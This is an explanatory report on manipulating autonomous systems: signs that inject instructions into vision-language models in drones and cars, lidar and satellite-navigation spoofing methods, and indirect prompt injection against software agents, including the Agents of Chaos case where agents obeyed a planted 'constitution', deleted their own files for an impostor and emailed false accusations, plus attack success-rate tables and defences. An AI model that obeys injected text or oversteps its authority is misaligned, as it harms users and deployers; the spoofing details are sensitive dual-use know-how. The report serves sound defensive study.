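Some experimental drones and cars use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and answers in text. Given a street scene, the model might answer "brake", and ordinary control software then applies the brakes. These models can read, so a manipulator can give them written instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with plain-language instructions for such systems. This is a physical form of indirect prompt injection. The camera works properly and the model reads the sign correctly, but the model then treats a stranger's words as a reason to act.

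The researchers did not need access to the model's parameters, but they assumed that the manipulator knew the model's standing instructions and could send it test pictures. A language model proposed short phrases for the signs, and a search program chose among them and adjusted the colours. The researchers tested the signs on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. In the first task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. In the second, a car had to decide what to do at a crossing. In the third, a police drone had to find a patrol car, and the sign was lettering on the roof of a decoy. The researchers also put printed signs in front of a small robot car while another robot blocked its path, and recorded whether the model told the car to drive on.

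The table shows how often each model gave the answer the manipulator wanted. The first three rows give results for pictures the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding the patrol car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
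| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 made many of these mistakes without any sign, so in the driving task the sign added only 18 percentage points. The effect on GPT-4o was much larger, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to the fact that it reads text better. In a flight simulator, a drone always chose to land on a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof saying it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

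The choice of words mattered most. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with badly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and signs with well-chosen words in optimised colours 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so passers-by might not understand them. In one test, the model's written reasoning included the risk that the robot could collide with something, but its output was still an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

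Both models date from 2024 and were not specially trained for driving or flying, so current or specialised systems may respond differently. The study proposes defences but does not measure how well they work. Filtering out all text would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the car from obeying a road worker's handwritten sign. Accepting instructions only from authenticated people works for a household robot that can recognise the residents, but not on a public street.

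### False echoes for laser rangefinders

A laser rangefinder, or lidar, sends out short pulses of infrared light and times their echoes. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond and has to go out and back, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 metres away. The sensor fires in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of dots. It normally accepts any pulse of the right wavelength as its own echo. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that an attacker who sends such a pulse does not touch the sensor or interfere with its digital processing, which makes the attack hard to detect.

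A manipulator can make a ranging sensor detect an object that isn't there by sending pulses that arrive when the object's echoes would. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 15 metres away. The simplest device records the sensor's pulses and sends them back, but this takes time, so the false points always appear farther away than the device. To make an object appear closer than the device, the manipulator must predict when and where the sensor will fire next. Many newer sensors vary their timing at random, which prevents this.

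Hiding a real object needs less precision. The manipulator fires pulses so rapidly that false returns swamp the real ones, and the points that should outline a pedestrian become scattered noise. Randomizing the timing of the sensor's pulses doesn't help, because the manipulator isn't trying to match it. Some newer sensors also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a particular gap and rejecting echoes without it. But if false pulses arrive often enough, some will have the right gap by chance. A more elaborate fingerprint would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

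*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* tested spoofing attacks on nine lidar sensors, old and new. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, the newer sensors largely resisted attacks that add fake objects but not attacks that hide real ones. Failing to brake for a hidden person is more dangerous than braking for a fake object.

Until recently, researchers had tested these attacks only indoors or on vehicles moving at walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that finds a lidar by the infrared light it emits and keeps a laser aimed at it. The device could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. It hid objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, the paper's figure for braking distance at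 that speed. A version for sensors with pulse fingerprinting succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away.

Sato and colleagues also tested a vehicle running Autoware, a widely used self-driving program, which failed to detect a mock car in its path and drove into it. They ran this test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. The tests show that the device can blind the sensor at road speed and that a blinded vehicle can crash, but none showed a vehicle crashing at 60 km/h. The device is also far harder to make than a sticker, and the researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

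A van also uses its lidar to work out where it is, by matching each scan to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes false pulses that disturb this matching where the surroundings have few distinctive shapes. In tests with real vehicles, the estimated position shifted by more than 4.2 metres with each of three popular matching programs. That is more than the width of a typical lane, so a van that relied on the estimate could leave the road while its software still placed it in the correct lane.

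### Drawing a receiver off its position

Navigation satellites broadcast coded signals that include the time of transmission. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With signals from four or more satellites, it can work out its position and correct its own clock. To measure the delay, the receiver continually shifts its own copy of each satellite's code to match the incoming signal. Spoofing exploits this process, which engineers call a tracking loop.

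In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), of the University of Texas, explain how their spoofer takes over a receiver without an obvious jump:

1. The spoofer receives the real satellite signals and works out what the target's antenna must be receiving at that moment.
2. It transmits counterfeits that match the real signals to within a few metres, too faint for the receiver to notice.
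3. It raises their power until they are slightly stronger than the real signals, and the tracking loops lock onto them. The calculated position has hardly changed.
4. It slowly shifts the timing of the counterfeits, and the loops follow. The calculated position drifts away from the true one.

The researchers consider the capture complete when each counterfeit signal is either two microseconds (equivalent to 600 metres) out of step with the real one or ten times as strong.

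In June 2012 researchers demonstrated satellite navigation spoofing on a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was hovering about 18 metres up, and the spoofer was on a hilltop 620 metres away. An autopilot moves a drone to close any gap between its calculated position and its intended one. If false signals place a hovering drone ten metres too far east, it flies ten metres west. When the spoofer made the drone appear to be rising, it dropped towards the ground, and a safety pilot was on hand to take over.

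The drone measured its height with an altimeter rather than satellite data. However, its software used the vertical speed from the satellite receiver to predict height between altimeter readings, so the false data still entered the height estimate. A second sensor protects a system only if the software does not mix the false data into the same estimate.

Crashing a drone by spoofing its navigation was fairly easy, but steering it was hard. The spoofer's operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, predict how the autopilot would react and guess where the drone was meant to go. This difficulty is one reason to doubt an Iranian engineer's claim that Iran used spoofing to land an American surveillance drone in 2011. Shepard and colleagues call the claim highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Pushing a drone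 off course, even across a border, takes less control than landing it at a chosen spot.

In 2012 the researchers estimated that more than a hundred academics worldwide could build such a spoofer from scratch within a year. By 2025, *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, a survey of attacks on drones, cited portable spoofers built from cheap radio equipment and public code. These simpler devices may not capture a receiver seamlessly, but many receivers will accept their signals anyway.

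Most receivers check whether the distances from different satellites agree on one position, which works well when one satellite is faulty. A spoofer that counterfeits the whole set can make all the distances agree on a false position. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) models a spoofer that does this with at most about twice the power of the real signals. A power meter can reveal a crude spoofer that drowns out the real signals, but not one that is only slightly stronger. The real signals still reach the receiver and distort its tracking, but echoes off buildings cause similar distortions. Extra antennas can show that all the signals come from one direction, though they add cost and weight.

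Satellite operators can authenticate their signals by adding a digital signature that only they can produce. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast such signatures. They stop a spoofer from inventing messages, but only if the receiver is built to check them. The signature doesn't authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. A spoofer can therefore still mislead the receiver by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them late, unless the receiver also checks the timing.

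### Cross-checks, adversarial training and safe stopping

Comparing one sensor with another is the most general defence, because the manipulator then has to deceive both in the same way at the same time. Its value depends on how the software combines their readings. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces each attack from the false signal to the crash. Hidden laser points cause a collision only if the software relies mainly on the lidar and the manipulator keeps deceiving it as the vehicle approaches. If the camera can overrule the lidar, this attack fails, though the manipulator may then prefer to attack the camera.

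Many cars have no such check for road signs. Wang and colleagues looked at the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offer sign recognition. For 12 of those 13, the websites and manuals mention only a camera as the source. The courier company's van could use a stored map to identify the stop sign at the junction even if its camera misread it, unless the sign was new or temporary.

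Vehicles can also compare measurements with each other. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had vehicles share laser scans, since an attacker can usually deceive only one vehicle at a time. Their method correctly identified each type of attack, but they tested it only in simulation. It also needs another suitably equipped vehicle nearby, and it creates a new vulnerability if an attacker can send false scans.

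Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. The developer picks the *θ* that gives the smallest loss after the manipulator has chosen the worst *δ* within the limit *ε*. Suppose this changes the weights in the four-pixel example to (2, 0, 2, 0) and the constant to 1.4. The original picture now scores 0.8 and the weights add up to 4, so no change below 0.2 per pixel can flip the answer, whereas 0.05 was enough to bring the old score to zero. But the classifier now ignores two pixels and will make more mistakes on pictures where they matter. The model is also protected only against the kind of change it was trained on. A sticker that darkens only the first pixel, from 0.6 to 0.1, lowers the score by 1 and still turns "stop" into "speed limit".

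A system that detects a deception but can't recover the truth can still stop safely. Shepard and colleagues recommended that larger civilian drones be able to detect spoofing and switch to a mode that doesn't need satellites. For a van, this could mean slowing down and pulling over. This works only if the system notices the deception in time, which remains difficult for lidar. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that existing countermeasures to rapid false pulses are not enough to stop a vehicle from missing pedestrians, because the point cloud no longer contains the information needed to reconstruct the scene. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full light signal the sensor receives, before that signal is reduced to points.

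Safe stopping also gives an attacker a weaker kind of control, because if a van pulls over whenever its sensors disagree, he can stop it by making them disagree. A fleet that stops on a motorway or in front of an ambulance can cause harm too. Carmakers therefore have to decide how much disagreement the van should tolerate before it stops. Tolerating more makes the van harder for an attacker to stop but leaves more deceptions undetected.

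## Hijacking software agents through what they read

Software agents encounter instructions from strangers far more often than the drone that obeyed the sign on the debris-covered roof, because most of their work is reading text that other people wrote.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Before each step, an agent's software joins the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, notes from memory and the contents of the last email, web page or tool result into a single sequence of tokens, called the context. The language model uses this sequence to work out what to write next. It has no separation between commands and data, unlike a well-written payroll program, which never runs text typed into an address field. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory, concludes that prompt injection is therefore a structural feature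 of these systems rather than a fixable bug.

Developers try to restore the separation by adding markers that show where each piece of text came from and by training models to rank the deployer's and the user's instructions above a stranger's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, lists both methods. But the markers are tokens too, so a manipulator can imitate them. Training makes the model less likely to obey a stranger but doesn't eliminate the risk.

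### From a marketing email to a missed deadline

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads its user's email. A manipulator sends what looks like a marketing message, with instructions for the assistant in the body. Nothing happens until the user asks the assistant to check for urgent mail. Its email tool then returns the recent messages, and the assistant's software adds all of them, including the manipulator's, to the context.

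At this point the model should write a summary. If the injection works, the model first writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the values to give it. This call marks another message, about a contract deadline, as read. Ordinary software carries out the call because it comes from the user's own agent, with the user's access rights. The model then writes a pleasant summary that leaves out the contract, and the user misses the deadline.

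Most users see only the agent's final reply. They could find the false step in the agent's log, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are too long and complex for people to check in practice.

Some injections do harm without any unusual tool call. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested text planted in documents that language models were processing for industrial tasks such as customs classification and quality inspection. The text had its intended effect in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Attempts to falsify the model's output worked best, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance, where a false entry might lead a factory to skip a repair.

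### Memory, reference databases and tools

The marketing email affects only one task. Once the agent discards the context containing the email, the manipulator has to send another message, unless he places his text somewhere the agent will read again.

An injection can persist in an agent's long-term memory. OpenClaw, the open-source agent program that Shapira and colleagues used, stores an agent's standing instructions, personality and user details in text files and loads them into the context at every turn. The agent can edit these files, so an injection can make it save a false rule that affects later tasks. Unlike data poisoning, this leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the owner can repair the agent by deleting the rule. But the owner has to find it first, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that manipulators can change a memory gradually to avoid notice.

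Many companies also give agents a reference database of manuals, policies or past cases to search. One planted document can mislead every agent that looks up its subject, for any user. For the attack to work, the search must return the document and the model must then act on it. *SearchInject* (2026) measured these two stages separately. All 104 of its planted passages reached the top five search results, and a filter cut that to 21. But it could not confirm any case in which either of two small models obeyed a passage, and it left 48 of 1,248 judgments unresolved. Getting a document into the results was evidently easier than getting a model to obey it, although a document that states a false fact would not need the model to obey anything.

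Attackers can also hijack an agent through its tools. An agent's context includes a description of each tool it may use, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre's warning about persuasive descriptions applies even before a tool runs. After the agent calls a tool, the reply also enters the context. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats a compromised tool as two threats, since it can both run malicious code and inject instructions. A developer who checks the tool's code for malware could still miss a misleading sentence in its description.

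### Two weeks with the agents of *Agents of Chaos*

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and lasting memory, and could run commands without restriction. The agents talked to their owners, to other people and to one another on Discord, a group messaging service. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

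In the case closest to a real hijacking, a researcher who did not own Ash proposed that the two of them write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub Gist, a public text-hosting service, where the researcher could edit it at any time. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways, including a security test day when they were to make other agents shut down. After a reminder to check what day it was, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email trying to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members with invented offences, and Ash removed those people from the server when asked to enforce it.

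The researcher corrupted Ash's memory without editing the memory file again, because the file held only a link, which stayed the same while the text behind it changed. An owner who checked the constitution on the first day and the memory file every day afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

Ash also sent the link to Jarvis and explained what the constitution was for, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. When an agent accepts a link from another agent, the manipulator can try to influence a second machine, with different files and contacts.

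In other cases the researchers just talked to the agents. One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed the impersonation because the account number had not changed. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access. Another researcher used the same trick to get Ash to email its whole contact list a false accusation against a named person. Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number contained in an email, but then sent the stranger the full email with the number in it.

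The agents also resisted many attacks. One agent refused to publish a fake system notice that carried hidden instructions for other agents. It then refused the same instructions in a picture, and rejected more than a dozen attempts to claim special authority with fake commands and tags. Communication between agents sometimes helped. An agent named Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was making the same suspicious request of both. Mira had complied with the request, but adopted a stricter rule after the warning.

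Agreement between agents was less reassuring when a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner, locked out by an impostor. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. If the claim had been true, both would have wrongly rejected it and reinforced each other's mistake.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, so they give no failure rates. Their agents also had far more power than a careful company would grant, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The constitution case shows one way a manipulator can gain lasting influence over an agent, and it shows that this influence can spread, but it does not show how often either would happen with a better-protected agent.

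### How often attacks succeed

In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models from 2025. Dziemian and colleagues, who collected the attempts, came mostly from the security firm Gray Swan and the laboratories whose models were tested. An attempt succeeded if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hid it from the user. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the agent's replies, so they adapted their attacks to its defences. They succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

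The rates for harmful actions alone were higher. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions, such as hiding the action, in about half of those. But participants could see the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which tool call to aim for, which a real attacker would first have to find out. The researchers also switched off most models' written reasoning. They consider their rates an upper limit for attacks completed in a single turn, not an estimate of how often agents are hijacked in practice.

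A success rate means little without the number of attempts. As with fake road signs, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, *k* independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Companies now publish some figures for repeated attempts in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The table combines results for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for the newer models from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's system card.

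| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 (57.1% with added safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted programming task | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
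| Claude Opus 5, same test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Meta's Muse Spark, same test | not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | not given | 20.0% within 15 |

For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts a 38% success rate within ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, but it predicts 99% within a hundred, where the measured rate was 63%. The attempts were therefore not independent. Injections succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others, so a manipulator who can choose among many targets is more likely to succeed than one who keeps trying the same target. At Opus 5's 0.2% rate, a single injection sent to 10,000 agents would hijack about 20 of them, if that rate held outside the test.

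Opus 5, from July 2026, is clearly more robust than its predecessors on this test, but comparisons between companies are less certain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan uses a trained attack program, Shade, to write an injection for a recorded session and then replays the session on the model under test. The report warns that a replay can make a different model behave oddly, and that Shade was trained against Claude models.

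Results also depend on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic tested browser agents with an adaptive attack program that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded when the model ran alone and 1.4% when it had improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Both results come from Anthropic, which sells the models.

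Cheaper models do worse in tests run outside the large laboratories. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise. The rate was 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a small Gemini model. These rates are per run, so they are comparable to the single-attempt column above. Although Haiku resisted most attacks, it completed 52.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% otherwise. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated a 99.6% chance that a very small open model would obey an injection at least once in ten attempts. An instruction in the prompt to guard against injections lowered this to 99.4%.

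Researchers staged all these attacks, and the figures do not show how many agents criminals have hijacked or what the victims lost. Security researchers have also found weaknesses in products already on sale. In 2025 Johann Rehberger reported one in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, that let injected text run code. Such a report shows that the product was open to attack, but confirming a loss requires an account from someone who suffered or investigated it.

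### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a reason that would hold even if models could perfectly separate instructions from data. The argument builds on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender may pass it on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions.

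Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and an email from a supplier says that its bank account has changed. The email contains no hidden command. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whether an action is right depends on the facts. The agent should pay into the new account if the supplier really has changed banks, and otherwise it should not.
2. The agent knows only what it observes. Some of this it can verify, such as the invoice number, and some it cannot, such as the supplier's change of bank.
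3. A manipulator can write an email that matches the honest one in everything the agent observes.
4. The agent chooses its action from its observations, so it must treat the two emails alike.

When an honest situation *s*⁺ and a fraudulent situation *s*⁻ produce the same observation *o*, the agent pays with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore pays wrongly in *s*⁻ with probability *p* and refuses wrongly in *s*⁺ with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. A better model would not lower the total, because *o* does not contain the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

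The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not proved that every deployment contains one. The "may" in their title reflects this limit. They argue that such pairs will become more common as agents work alone for longer, and that a manipulator can invent an unlimited number of stories, while each verification method covers only some of them.

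Even under the theorem, one error can cost much more than the other. Suppose 1% of such emails are fraudulent, paying a fraudulent one costs $20,000, and wrongly refusing a legitimate one causes a $50 late fee. Paying every time costs an average of $200 per email, while refusing every time costs $49.50. The agent should refuse, and the company loses very little. The dilemma is serious only when both errors are expensive or the agent refuses so often that it becomes useless.

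The experiments in the paper support the third premise. The researchers wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that somebody had already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply. Two widely used injection detectors could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply to these emails in only 0.67% of cases. When a second model rewrote the emails after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three independent series, the success rate rose to 96.7% over 150 scenarios. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user that gave permission. The emails refined against Sonnet also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, without further changes.

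This rate is much higher than in the table, but the conditions favoured the manipulator. The attacking model could read the agent's standing instructions. Those instructions told the agent to send mail directly when it judged this appropriate and never to ask the user first, which removed the simplest way of checking a forged permission. The unauthorised act was usually a polite confirmation, and the agent might have been more suspicious of a request to send out passwords. The experiment shows that a low score against fixed attacks is weak evidence about adaptive ones, and that agents can mistake a forged quotation for the user's own words.

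Agents also overstepped their authority when nobody was attacking. In another test, a colleague's email contained one request the agent was allowed to carry out and one it was not. GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden request in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user stated the limit explicitly, the rates fell to 12% and 0%.

### Limiting what an agent may do

A deployer can accept that some injections will succeed and limit what those injections can do. Practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal never to give one agent all three. Under that rule, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can search the user's inbox could not send anything out, so an injection could not make it leak the inbox.

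Banning an action sets *p* to zero in the theorem, which makes fraud through that action impossible but also makes every honest request for it fail. If the agent's job never requires the action, the ban blocks no honest requests. An assistant that only summarises mail never needs to make payments, so there is no situation *s*⁺ in which it should, and the proof does not apply. Limiting actions works best in such cases, and many of the excessive powers in *Agents of Chaos* are of this kind. Ash could not have expelled anyone from the server without the right to remove members.

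The theorem does apply when the job requires the dangerous action. An agent that pays invoices, for example, must sometimes accept new account details from outside. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend verification, which gives the agent different observations for genuine and fraudulent changes. The company could call the supplier on a number it already has, or accept account changes only with a digital signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to cutting agents off from outside text altogether, because an agent that ignored everything in an email would also ignore a genuine approval.

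CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, tries to let an agent use outside text without following instructions hidden in it. It turns the user's request into a small program before untrusted data can influence the plan. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks uses that break a fixed rule. A sentence planted in an email cannot add a step to the program, but it can still supply a false account number to a step that needs one, unless a rule requires that number to come from a trusted source. Someone has to write that rule, and it will also block legitimate changes to the account number until they have been checked.

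Fixed rules do not weaken when the model does. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the results for a rule-based monitor did not change when measured obedience rates replaced assumed ones. Gaps in the rules of one version of the monitor still let 7.7% of attacks through within ten attempts.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes such limits on nine agents in daily use at a healthcare technology company. An early check found twelve access keys in one agent's settings file, where a hijacked agent could have read and sent them. Under the new design, each agent runs in an isolated environment. A separate program holds the keys and adds them to approved requests, so the agent never has them. The network blocks every destination not on the agent's list. The isolation adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes at least half a second to reply.

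Maiti, who helped develop this design, concludes that it covers every attack pattern in *Agents of Chaos*. The constitution case gives some reason to doubt that. The approved list of destinations for research and development agents includes GitHub, and the constitution was on GitHub's text-hosting service, so the list might have let the document through. A manipulator could try to send stolen data out the same way. The other controls would still have kept the keys out of reach.

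Many deployers also require a person to approve payments, deletions and other serious steps. The agent has to ask the right person. In another of the case studies, Ash asked for confirmation twice before wiping its email setup, but it asked the outsider who had requested the deletion and never its owner. Even the owner may approve the twentieth request of the day without reading it, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this creates only an illusion of oversight. Approval also gives little protection if the person sees only the agent's own summary, which the manipulator may have influenced. The invoice clerk needs to see the old account number beside the new one, and the source of the new one.

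Restricting an agent's actions protects least against false content. The assistant in the marketing email example only had to mark a message as read and leave it out of a summary. Both actions are part of its normal work, and neither involves contacting an outsider. Falsifying the maintenance reports required even less access, because an agent whose only permission is to write a report can still write a false one, and an engineer may then act on it.

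## How much control corrupted data gives, and who still has control

Someone who plants a false entry in a maintenance report controls little beyond the report's wording. The engineer may spot the error, the machine may keep running without the repair, and if it fails, the manipulator does not control who is nearby. Someone who breaks into the machine's controller and operates it directly controls almost all of this. Most people who corrupt an autonomous system's data have more control than the first manipulator and less than the second.

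### Taking over a system or making it err

In a complete takeover, a hacker locks out the deployer and replaces the operator. He gives the orders, watches the results and corrects his mistakes. Kwik considers this case legally simple, because the hacker is using a captured weapon and must follow the same rules as anyone else who fires a weapon. In an induced error, the system still runs the deployer's software on the deployer's mission, and the manipulator has changed only something the system learned or sensed.

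A machine is easier to take over the more autonomous it is. A 2015 article in Defense One, an American defence publication, pointed out that an intruder who wants to steer a remotely piloted aircraft has to replicate the pilot's controls. With a more autonomous aircraft, he only has to alter its higher-level guidance, because its own software does the flying. An intruder who enters one false destination may therefore gain most of the control he would have from seizing the control room.

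An attacker doesn't need live contact with the system. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, infiltrated the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) note in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that it needed human help to get in but then manipulated data without real-time instructions from its creators. Its creators had made their choices beforehand, as someone who plants a backdoor does.

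### Outcome, moment, reliability and duration

How much control a manipulator has depends partly on whether he can choose the outcome, choose the moment, rely on success, and sustain the effect. The table applies these four criteria to four kinds of manipulation, using the experimental results from the earlier sections.

| Manipulation | Outcome | Moment | Reliability | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
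| Backdoor | His choice, but fixed before training ends | His choice, if he can present the trigger | Often above 90% in experiments | Can survive retraining, though each activation may be brief |
| General poisoning | More errors of any kind | Whenever the deployer uses the system | Accuracy falls, but no particular error is certain | Until the developer notices and retrains |
| Altered sign | Whatever one misreading can cause | He picks the place, but must wait for a vehicle | From almost never to above 90%, depending on the system | Until someone removes it |
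| Injected instruction | Anything the agent's tools allow | When the agent next reads the text | From 0.2% per attempt to above 90% after repeated refinement | One task, or longer if it reaches the agent's memory |

The backdoor gives the manipulator the most control over timing. It can also reach many machines at once, since a fleet usually runs copies of one model, and Kwik warns that a single trigger could briefly affect all of them. But the manipulator can only trigger the behaviour he trained. Of all the manipulations in the table, an injection like the one used on the agent Ash comes closest to a takeover. The researcher who got Ash to save a link to a "constitution" was less certain to succeed than someone using a backdoor, but he had more freedom because he could rewrite the document whenever he had a new idea.

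General poisoning gives the manipulator the least control. Kwik compares it to a smokescreen against a laser-guided bomb, which makes the bomb less accurate, though the defender cannot predict where it will land. Lower accuracy may be all the manipulator wants. If a drone makes enough mistakes of almost any kind, its owner will stop trusting it and take it out of service.

An altered image gives control only over the functions that use the image. In 2019, Kwik recounts, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent made passing Teslas switch on their windscreen wipers by hiding a pattern in the picture on a roadside television screen. The pattern gave them no control over the steering.

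Controlling a machine's behaviour is also different from controlling the harm it causes. Suppose a van misreads the doctored stop sign on 90% of its trips, and a cyclist is crossing on one trip in fifty. The van misreads the sign while a cyclist is crossing on only 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of trips. The manipulator has largely determined the van's mistake but left the victim to chance. If he uncovers the sign only when he sees a particular cyclist approaching, he can use the same sticker to choose the victim too.

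Measuring how reliably a manipulation works requires knowing what the system would have done without it. In the driving test with printed commands, the smaller model often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, so a court that looked only at its error rate with a sign would overstate the manipulator's influence.

### The Oslo Manual's rule

Rule 45 of the *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) makes a person who wrests control of a weapon system responsible for its subsequent use "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control ...". A hacker who steers a drone for five minutes is therefore responsible for its use during those five minutes. The rule does not separately mention timing, although a manipulator who can choose when to act can often choose the victim as well. A group of experts wrote the manual, and it does not bind states as a treaty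 would.

The commentary on the rule adds three cases in which the hacker interferes with the weapon without gaining complete control:

1. He knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon strike a target, or a category of targets, of his choice. He is responsible for the consequences.
2. He intends the weapon to strike civilians or others whom the law protects, or to strike indiscriminately, meaning without distinguishing military targets from civilians. He is again responsible for the consequences.
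3. He does not intend indiscriminate strikes, but they are a foreseeable result of his interference. He has probably breached more general duties to take care of civilians and protect them from military operations.

Kwik infers that when a manipulator foresees a result but does not aim for it, the special duties of the attacking side stay with the deployer. Suppose two hackers each make the same gun fire at random in the same street, one wanting this and the other only foreseeing it. Only the hacker who wanted it would take on those duties. Kwik would give more weight to what the manipulator could foresee.

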